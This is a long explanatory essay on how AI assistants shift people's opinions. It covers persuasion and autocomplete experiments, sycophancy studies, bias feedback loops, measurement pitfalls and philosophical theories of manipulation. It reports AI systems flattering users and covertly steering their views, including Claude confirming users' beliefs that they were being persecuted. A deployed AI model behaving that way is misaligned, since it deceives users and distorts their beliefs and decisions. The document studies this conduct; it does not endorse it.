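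*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive on three political issues as 30- to 60-second campaign videos made by people. Jones and colleagues cite other experiments in which models did as well as expert political consultants and debaters.

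Vargiu and Nai argue that AI persuasion works on a different scale from political advertising, which typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a shift of 2 or 3 points in how likely people say they are to vote for a candidate isn't the same as 2% or 3% of them changing their vote. The direct comparison with campaign videos is fairer, because both groups answered the same questions. The evidence shows that a chatbot told to persuade can do so, but not that it persuades much better than a good advertisement. A chatbot can, however, talk individually with a very large number of people, if they are willing.

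### A slant the user doesn't see

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them got suggestions for continuing their text from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour or criticise social media.

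In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone. Assistants slanted for and against social media moved opinions in opposite directions, each by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22 and 0.19). On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter accepted no suggestions.

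Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose their hypotheses to fit the results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions from GPT-4 leaned left or right depending on the topic.

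People who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. That is roughly 12% of the scale's range, similar to the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, although the topics and scales differ. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's attitudes weeks earlier. Since then, attitudes had shifted among people who saw the suggestions but not in the control group.

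The suggestions may have shifted people's opinions by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave another group in the first experiment a list of the assistant's arguments to read before writing. The list shifted people's opinions less than the suggestions did, so new arguments can explain only part of the shift. Seeing the suggestions while writing may also have made one side easier to think of, or people may have inferred their opinions from what they wrote. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

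Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, which probably makes the result stronger. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than the others.

Most people didn't seem to notice the slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Some of them may have found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided, so the figure may overstate how many people missed the slant. Jakesch and colleagues, who used similar wording, found that 30% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant opposed their views, but only 10% did when it supported them.

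Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the slant in the suggestions before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Even someone who believes such a warning may not know how to correct for the slant, because they can't tell from the warning what they would have thought without the suggestions.

These experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift users' attitudes, but they didn't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are. The researchers deliberately used strong slants. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with daily use of the same assistant.

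### The leanings of an ordinary assistant

Models can have leanings that nobody intended. Jakesch and colleagues cite small audits in which GPT-3's values were closer to those dominant in the United States than to those of other cultures. When Abdulhai and colleagues had newer models revise students' essays, the revisions mostly moved towards support for self-driving cars. Users might absorb these leanings, but testing whether they do requires a comparison with people who had no assistant.

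The tests closest to this question found little effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) cite two experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In one, by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on people's attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. In the other, by Sun and Wang, people's attitudes to autonomous vehicles were largely unchanged. In the charity experiment described earlier, ChatGPT's advice didn't change how much people gave.

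Even a chatbot that was trying to persuade people moved their support for presidential candidates by only 2 to 3 points, so a mild default leaning is unlikely to shift views on polarised issues by more than that. It might have more influence on a question the user has never considered, such as whether to legalise psychedelics.

Several randomised experiments with control groups, the largest involving tens of thousands of people, show that models can move opinions when someone has told them to persuade or given them a slant. The evidence that ordinary assistants draw users towards the model's own political or moral views is much weaker. The idea is plausible, but it rests mainly on studies of what models write, and the few tests on people mostly found no shift. There is much more evidence on whether ordinary assistants influence people by agreeing with them.

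### Why agreement keeps people apart

A sycophantic model gives different answers to people with different views, so it doesn't draw everyone towards the same conclusion. The earlier rule for taking advice shows how this works. Suppose a model has a default answer, but moves part of the way from there towards the user's own answer:

advice = default + s × (own answer − default)

If s is 0, everyone hears the default. If s is 1, the model repeats each user's own answer back to them. If s is above 1, the model goes further in the user's direction than the user did. When everyone gives the advice the same weight w, the gap between any two people changes to

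new gap = (1 − w × (1 − s)) × old gap

The table applies this to the five people from the start, whose answers were 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The default is 60 and everyone gives the advice half weight.

| How far the model follows the user (s) | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone hears the default) | 55 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 (halfway to the user's answer) | 52.5 | 15.9 |
| 1 (the user's own answer) | 50 | 21.2 |
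| 1.5 (beyond the user's answer) | 47.5 | 26.5 |

When a model steers everyone toward the same default, the spread of their opinions halves. The more sycophantic the model is, the more of that spread remains, but a moderately sycophantic model still brings people closer together. It drives them apart only if it pushes them further in the direction they already lean, for example by giving someone slightly inclined to quit a job several new reasons to do so.

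Sycophancy can also entrench users' differences without changing anyone's answer. When a model repeats people's views back to them, they may take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. They will then probably give less weight to what they hear next, including good evidence that they are wrong. A model that gave everyone the same default answer would at least show some of them that another answer was possible.

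### Testing an agreeable assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary sycophancy makes people's decisions diverge. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, after talking with one that imitated products like ChatGPT, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted up to four minutes.

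The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it gave were on the user's side. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the conversations would drive people apart.

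This fits the middle rows of the table. When 62% of a chatbot's arguments support the user's side, the other 38% oppose it, and some of those will be new to the user. People's choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more opposing arguments and stated more facts. On questions with a right answer, the conversations also made people somewhat more accurate, so part of the convergence came from correcting mistakes. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between these questions and matters of preference, where people may have had good reasons to differ.

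The chatbot with extra instructions was about twice as sycophantic as the ordinary one (a difference of 59 percentage points instead of 29). It brought people's views together less, but didn't drive them significantly further apart than no conversation at all. So sycophancy can affect people's views, but it took much more than usual to cancel out the effect of the information. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model.

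Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only an unusual amount has an effect. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Another possible explanation is that flattery makes people more willing to accept criticism, but the study found no evidence for that. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. In their experiments, the model was trying to change people's minds, and the researchers didn't control how much it flattered them, so it may have used more flattery with people who were already easier to persuade.

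The decisions in the experiment involved only small sums or hypothetical situations, and a leaning formed a minute ago is easier to change than a long-held belief. The experiment also measured the gap between two groups, so it is better evidence about homogenisation than about a shift in the overall average.

### When people want to hear they are right

Sycophancy may do more harm in personal conflicts, where users want support and the model has only their account. The Transmitter reports that in a study published in *Science* in March 2026, 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted sycophantic replies more and often described the models that gave them as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* adds that these replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the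 relationship.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this experiment compared a model instructed to be sycophantic with one instructed not to be. It shows that the amount of sycophancy matters, but not whether people would have behaved better with no model at all. Someone who complains about a partner to a close friend instead of a model may also hear that they are right.

A model that disagrees with its users doesn't always bring them closer to other people's views either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots that argued from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots influenced attitudes overall, but the conversations suggested that people with more extreme views might hold more firmly to them when a chatbot contradicted them. That finding was exploratory, and Hackenburg and colleagues found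 that people who initially disagreed with a chatbot changed their views more than average.

### Biases that feed on themselves

People also influence models, through the text and ratings that developers use in training. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined influence in both directions, in experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems amplified the biases in human judgments, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased. Interacting with AI increased bias more than interacting with other people did, partly because of how participants perceived AI. When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed about a third of their answers.

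How far a system biases people's answers can depend on whether developers retrain it on those answers. Suppose people overestimate something by 3 points, and a system trained on their answers triples the error to 9. If people move a third of the way towards the system's answer, their error rises to 5. If they keep using the same system, their error rises to 6.3 and then gradually towards a limit of 9. If developers instead retrain the system on the new answers and it triples the error again, the system's error rises to 15 and people's to 8.3, and both errors grow with each further round.

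Such a bias can persist after people stop using the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a task that resembled medical diagnosis, with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error after they lost access to the AI. The influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's judgments more stereotyped, while suggestions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias.

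Glickman and Sharot show that a feedback loop can amplify bias, but quick judgments in an experiment are very different from political or moral opinions. An ordinary assistant will amplify a bias this way only if its training exaggerates what people already think, and developers can also train it to reduce the bias.

### Rates in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a model read and classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting following the model's advice.

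| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs of distorted moral judgments | None detected | – |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it because the words didn't sound like their own.

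When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the most common reason was sycophantic agreement, and Claude rarely made things up. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude agreed, and the user built on its answer. Most of these conversations escalated in this way. In some of the severe ones, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. So in the worst cases, Claude pushed people further in directions they had already chosen, rather than towards a view that Claude had introduced.

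These rates could be too low or too high. Many people who regret following advice never return to the same conversation to say so, so Sharma and colleagues consider the figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound. But when distortion is this rare, even a few false positives from the classifier could greatly inflate the rates. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the rate for distorted beliefs. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. The study also didn't measure what the same people would have believed or done without Claude, and some of them probably held these beliefs before they opened the chat.

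In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Conlon and Schwardmann found no general trend towards more sycophantic models, so the rise may be due to changes in who rated conversations or in what people discussed with Claude.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which could be a problem if developers train models on such ratings. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Both findings could be true, since someone deciding how to invest wants information, while someone who believes a partner has wronged them may want agreement. If so, developers who rely on average ratings could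 conclude that users dislike flattery, even though users like it in the conversations where it does the most harm.

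## How can influence be measured without overstating it?

Sharma and colleagues' counts have no counterfactual baseline, so they don't show what the same people would have concluded without Claude. A model's effect on a person is the difference between the two conclusions:

effect = conclusion with the model − conclusion under the baseline

Researchers can't observe what one person concludes both with and without a language model on the same occasion, so they randomly assign people to one condition or the other and compare the groups. Comparing averages can show whether conclusions shifted in one direction, but detecting whether they became more alike also requires comparing the spread within each group.

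*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned a conversation with a chatbot, but not the effect of what the conversation contains. A therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a rude chatbot will have very different conversations, partly because of what they type. So if people who heard more opposing arguments change their minds more, the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have asked for those arguments because they were already open to persuasion.

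### Compared with what?

The same model's influence can look strong or unremarkable depending on the baseline. Several of the results below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce. The others come from Jones and colleagues and from the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*.

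| Outcome | With the model | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a confident, correct answer | 42% | 17% (one-line hint) |
| Accepted the adviser's position | 83% | 65% (human adviser) |
| Change in belief about trivia answers | 17 points | 9 points (human persuader) |
| Change in opinion after reading about a policy | 9 points | 8 points (human baseline) |
| Change in opinion after reading propaganda | 21.2 points | 23 points (real covert propaganda) |
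| Average donation from a £97 prize | £25.80 | £28.30 (human adviser), £30.40 (no adviser) |

The real propaganda was slightly more persuasive than the model-written propaganda, whose effect would look alarming if compared only with a group that read nothing. Four of the seven experiments that Bengio and colleagues list have no human baseline. The studies of how similar models' answers are also lacked one.

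The measured effect of conversation depends on the static text it is compared with. Jones and colleagues used a hint that only named an answer, so the gap between 17% and 42% includes the effect of hearing any argument. Hackenburg and colleagues used a persuasive written message, and conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. They also report these gains as relative increases of 41% and 52%, which is correct but sounds much larger.

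A fair comparison with human advisers is hard to arrange. In the charity experiment, the human advisers were other paid participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT. Only 64% of the people they advised believed their adviser was human. A professional adviser or a friend might have had more influence.

A model can look unusual even against a better baseline. The paper on the charity experiment points out that the *Science* study of sycophancy took its human replies mostly from Reddit, where people expect an argument. In the paper's own matched conversations, ChatGPT still affirmed what the person planned to do 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisers.

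Web search is often the most realistic baseline, but search engines now show AI summaries, and researchers who remove them create a kind of search that fewer people use. Researchers must choose whether to measure the effect of AI in general or the effect of switching from search to a chatbot.

### Why effects can look too large

People who give their opinion before and after talking to a persuasive chatbot can often guess what the researchers expect. A control group only partly solves this, because its members haven't heard which way their opinions are expected to change. Decisions that require people to give something up are a better test, and in the charity experiment ChatGPT's higher ratings did not carry over to donations.

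Participants in experiments may also have conversations they might never have chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, and on average they continued for seven, so they were probably interested. But they had already signed up for a paid study. Bengio and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, people may hear competing views, and changing one's mind wrongly has more serious consequences.

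Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of AI use. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) also measured them later. The researchers asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, and gave them a values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything. The others read fixed considerations that the same models had written. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, and away from relations with others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the fixed text did. By the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference was close to zero.

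Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot meant to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later.

A simple before-and-after comparison also exaggerates the models' influence if the change had already begun before they arrived. In Kaggle programs, for example, the use of random seed 42 rose by 50 points, but the earlier trend alone would have produced about 14 of those points.

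Selective publication exaggerates effects most when studies are small. Suppose a model's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a study has 18 people in each of two groups. The groups must differ by about 0.68 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant, which will happen less than one time in ten. If journals and newspapers report only those results, every reported effect will be more than three times its true size.

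Papers can also overstate the findings they cite. *PAUSE* (2026) says an analysis of 3.2 million tutoring interactions, apparently the ALEKS study described earlier, found "a durable cost" on later supervised tests. That study's estimate is too imprecise to support such a firm claim.

People can agree with a model without having been influenced by it. Forecasters and models both move towards the truth, so Spiro had to control for what happened. What a model chooses when asked directly is also a poor guide to the advice it gives. When the researchers in the charity experiment asked ChatGPT how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Anyone who had tested only the model's own choice would have expected it to make people far more generous.

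### Why effects can look too small

"No significant difference" often means that a study was too small to show whether there was a difference. In one experiment, people who consulted ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser. The published intervals imply that the true difference could be from about £10 less to £1 more. A £10 fall would be a third of the average donation, so this experiment is weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice has no effect on generosity.

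Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. After talking with a human adviser, one person in the charity experiment cut their planned donation by £97 and another raised theirs by £72. Jakesch and colleagues tested two writing assistants that favored opposite views, and pooling the users of both would hide most of each assistant's influence.

Jones and colleagues warn that one-off experiments could underestimate influence, because small effects may accumulate over many conversations and people may come to trust an assistant they use every day. They add that such experiments could instead overestimate influence if people gradually learn when a model is unreliable. Their participants trusted the model from the start, and without feedback its success in persuading them did not change systematically. But five conversations in one sitting can't show what happens after months of use,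 when people may also have become attached to the assistant.

Control groups that already use AI are a growing problem. If everyone who uses the model is affected equally, then

measured difference = (share using it in the treatment group − share using it in the control group) × effect

Suppose using a model moves opinions by 10 points. If everyone in the treatment group uses it and so does half the control group, the study will find a difference of only 5 points. Banning AI during the experiment doesn't fully solve this, because members of the control group may have picked up habits or opinions from a chatbot before the study began.

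### From ten points to a third of a point

A purely hypothetical calculation shows how a large effect in the laboratory can become a small one in a population. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points out of 100. In the population, 20% of people encounter such a conversation, half of those pay attention, and 30% of the effect lasts:

10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.3 points

One person in ten ends up 3 points from where they started, and the other nine don't move. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

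| Hypothetical change | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 points |
| 80% of people encounter the conversation | 1.2 points |
| The same people have one every month, and 30% of their total shift survives each month | 0.43 points |
| The same people have 12, and each leaves a permanent 3 points | 3.6 points |
| Half the conversations argue for the opposite side | 0 points |
| People would otherwise have read a text that moved them 7 points | 0.09 points |

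Repetition adds little if the effect keeps fading. In the third row, each person carries over about 4.3 points from one month to the next, however many years this continues. In the fourth row, the people who pay attention move 36 points in a year. That is hard to believe for most opinions, since later conversations would probably repeat arguments people had already heard. So the most important unknown is whether what remains of an effect after a month is permanent or keeps fading. A single follow-up after a month, like Hackenburg and colleagues', can't show which.

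A shift of 0.3 points could matter in a close vote, but almost no experiment could detect it. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 109,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers therefore have to estimate each part of the calculation separately, and an error in any part carries through to the result.

### A small study with large claims

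Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) chose good baselines in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They randomly assigned 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), with Google or with no tools. Each person took part in three sessions, and the Google group searched with AI answers switched off. The researchers used EEG caps, which record the brain's electrical activity, to estimate how strongly activity in different regions was connected. Connectivity was strongest without tools and weakest with ChatGPT.

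In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who used ChatGPT had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, and none quoted it correctly. The other groups did much better. This result is believable even in a small sample, though unsurprising, since people remember less of a text they did not fully write. By the third session, 12 of the 18 could quote correctly.

The larger claim, that using ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt" which remains when people stop, rests mainly on a fourth session with only 18 people. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT, and all of them returned to topics they had written about before. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the no-tools group had shown in its later sessions, but stronger connectivity than that group had shown in its first. No group repeated a topic under its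 original condition, so the study can't separate the effect of past ChatGPT use from the effect of returning to an old topic.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That target is strict, but even the more usual 80% would require roughly 100. They also note that the study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. If ChatGPT had no effect, about 50 of 1,000 uncorrected tests would still come out significant.

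Some of the reporting is inconsistent too. In their discussion, Kosmyna and colleagues write that 11% of the former ChatGPT users quoted correctly in the fourth session, compared with 78% of the other group. Stanković and colleagues point out that an earlier passage in the same paper gives the opposite result. They also object that weaker brain connectivity needn't mean less thinking. Kosmyna agrees that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, and says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that it can be a sign of inefficiency or overload. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are epistemological as well as technical.

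Much of the press ignored these limits. Nguyen wrote that AI "is rotting our brains" in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*. An article by Betts (2026), published 15 months after the study, describes the results as "horrifying" in its full headline. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) had asked journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "terrifying findings".

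Some of the overstatement came from the paper itself. It lists its small sample and single model as limitations, but its opening summary includes the claims that there was "a likely decrease in learning skills" and that the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels". The study gives reasonable evidence that people remember less of an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but very little evidence of lasting harm. The learning trials described earlier give better evidence on that question.

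### Studies that would do better

Researchers could improve the evidence most directly by randomising access for months instead of minutes. They could give a model to people who don't yet use one, or pay regular users to stop, and test everyone at intervals both with and without it. They would need to limit dropout, because people who leave may differ from those who stay. They would also need to record what the group without the model used instead, since that is the baseline.

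Many people won't accept such restrictions. In an encouragement design, researchers leave everyone free to choose but randomly offer some people a reason to use the model, such as a free subscription. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. Suppose 70% of the first group and 50% of the second use the model, and their average opinions differ by 1 point. The estimated effect of using it is

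1 / (0.70 − 0.50) = 5 points

This applies only to people whose use depended on the offer. It also assumes that the offer affected opinions only by changing who used the model, and that it discouraged nobody from using it. The design avoids comparing keen users with people who dislike AI, but it needs very large samples. If the offer changes the behaviour of only one person in five, the study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everybody complied.

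Employers and schools often introduce a model in stages, and researchers can use the offices still waiting as a baseline. Suppose the standard deviation of staff's estimates falls from 20 to 14 in offices that have the model, and from 20 to 18 in offices that don't. The model's estimated effect is a fall of 4, not 6. This accounts for trends that affect every office, especially if the employer chooses the order at random. If keen offices go first, they might have changed anyway. Staff still waiting may also use chatbots on their own phones, which would make the effect look smaller.

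Researchers should register how they will measure both the average and the spread of people's answers before they see the data. Otherwise, they can look for a shift in the average, find none, and then report whichever of many similarity scores happens to be significant. They also need to plan for the larger samples that measuring spread requires. If answers follow a bell curve, a study needs about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the standard deviation. With about 50 per group, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation would have to fall by about a third for an 80% chance of detection. They found no detectable convergence in people's values or advice. Their measures were more complex than a standard deviation, but they could probably still have missed a moderate amount of convergence.

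## What separates legitimate influence from steering?

Better measurements would show how much models influence people, but not whether that influence is legitimate. Someone who is certain that antibiotics will cure their cold may give up that belief entirely once a doctor explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work on viruses. Few people would object to that influence, although the change is large. But an invented statistic is objectionable even if it moves someone's opinion by only two points.

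A method of influence may be objectionable even when it moves someone toward what they wanted. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Noggle finds it plausible that the friend did nothing wrong on balance, but also that helping her without manipulation would have been better.

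Honest persuasion is also hard to separate from manipulation in experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of questions about policy, finance and health, in studies with 10,101 people. They called their measure of success "persuasive efficacy", because honest arguments may have caused some of the change they observed. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

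Legitimate influence works through honest reasons and evidence that the person is able to weigh. Steering moves a person towards a conclusion by means that bypass or undermine their own weighing of reasons. Philosophers usually discuss steering under the name of manipulation, and they disagree about where it begins. These four cases help to compare their accounts:

- Someone has £1,000 and asks an assistant whether to pay off a credit card debt at 20% interest or open a savings account at 4%. The assistant recommends paying off the debt, because this saves £200 a year in interest and the account would earn only £40.
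- Someone is writing about the death penalty with an autocomplete tool. The tool suggests true and sensible sentences, but nearly all of them support one side. The company behind it chose this slant and tells nobody.
- Someone plans to leave a secure job and put all their savings into a restaurant. The plan is a bad one. The assistant calls it brave and well thought out, as it would almost any plan, and says nothing about the risks.
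- Millions of people ask an assistant how much to save each month. It assumes that they will retire at 65, because most of the advice in its training text does. It doesn't mention the assumption, and few users notice.

### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Persuasion and coercion are different because they are open, as when a colleague makes an argument or a robber points a gun. People can take an attempt to influence them into account only if they know about it. The definition fits the autocomplete tool well, since its users think they are only getting help with their sentences.

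But people can also manipulate one another openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) gives the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, an employee keeps offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic colleague, hoping to win a promotion they both want, and makes no secret of the reason.

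Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the definition. If a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, because the influence isn't hidden. Whether manipulation occurs then depends partly on how alert the victim is. Governments could then also abolish manipulation by teaching the public to spot it, without requiring anything of manipulators.

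Defenders of the definition can reply that the daughter made her own decision, though for a bad reason, and that if she couldn't resist, her father coerced her. This reply works less well for the autocomplete tool. In the experiments described earlier, warning people about the slant before they wrote did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. If a warning means the influence is no longer hidden, then the people who were warned were not manipulated, even though their opinions moved just as far. To avoid this conclusion, defenders would have to say that influence remains hidden as long as people can't tell how it affects them, but people often can't tell how ordinary advice affects them either.

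Hidden influence is one version of a broader idea, that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, which, if it worked as people imagine, would make viewers buy a drink without thinking. By that standard, hardly anything is manipulation, since even the target of a guilt trip thinks before acting. But if the definition covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and even dressing smartly for a job interview. Some philosophers respond that emotional appeals can be rational too, but they then have to say which ones are, which is close to the original question.

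Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that a very trustworthy adviser also bypasses deliberation, because people believe what it tells them. Someone who pays off a credit card on an assistant's advice, without reading its arithmetic, has barely reasoned. Calling this manipulation would be strange, since people often sensibly take an expert's word.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a more promising version. He argues that manipulators exploit their target's reasoning instead of going around it. They interfere with a person's efforts to respond to reasons, making the person respond less well. This describes the autocomplete tool better than bypassing does, because its users read the suggested sentences and think about them, and the slant affects them through that thinking. But there are many kinds of reasons, including moral reasons, self-interested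 reasons and reasons a person mistakenly believes they have. An account like Renzo's is difficult to apply until it specifies which of these a manipulator interferes with.

### Bad reasons and careless ones

Noggle's own theory, first published in 1996, is that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires and emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The theory also explains how someone can manipulate people using only true statements. The sentences that the autocomplete tool suggests may all be accurate, but together they draw the writer's attention away from half of the argument.

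Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's ideals, so someone who frightens a friend about vaccines and sincerely believes the fear is justified isn't manipulating the friend. Others prefer an objective standard, but then somebody has to decide which fears are justified. Both options raise problems for language models, because a model may have no standards of its own, and its developer's standards may be what users want protection from.

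Pressure is a bigger problem for the theory. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking anyone, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Noggle's newer version (2025) therefore defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's better judgment as a mistake. A parent who buys the phone just to stop the nagging, while still thinking it's a bad idea, makes this mistake. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still an open question.

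Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude rather than the target's mistake. On this account, someone manipulates a person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons for it to the person. Klenk calls this careless influence. The car salesman is careless if he would use either a sound argument or an appeal to pride, whichever sold more. A company is careless if it trains a model to win users' approval and ignores whether users can learn anything about their plans from the model's praise.

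Klenk's account of manipulation covers much of everyday life. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, because they care more about getting shoes on than about explaining why. The same goes for officials who nudge people, for example by having canteens put the healthiest food at eye level. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it means that we need a further theory to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence.

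The definition also covers some sound arguments. Suppose a lawyer shows a jury conclusive evidence only because it will win the case, and would have used a trick if that had worked better. The lawyer meets both of Klenk's conditions, even though the jurors received excellent reasons. If a developer trained a model purely to please people, its advice about the credit card would also meet them, even if the advice included the arithmetic. The user would have little reason to object to that advice, though good reason to worry about the model's next answer.

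### What a well-informed person would endorse

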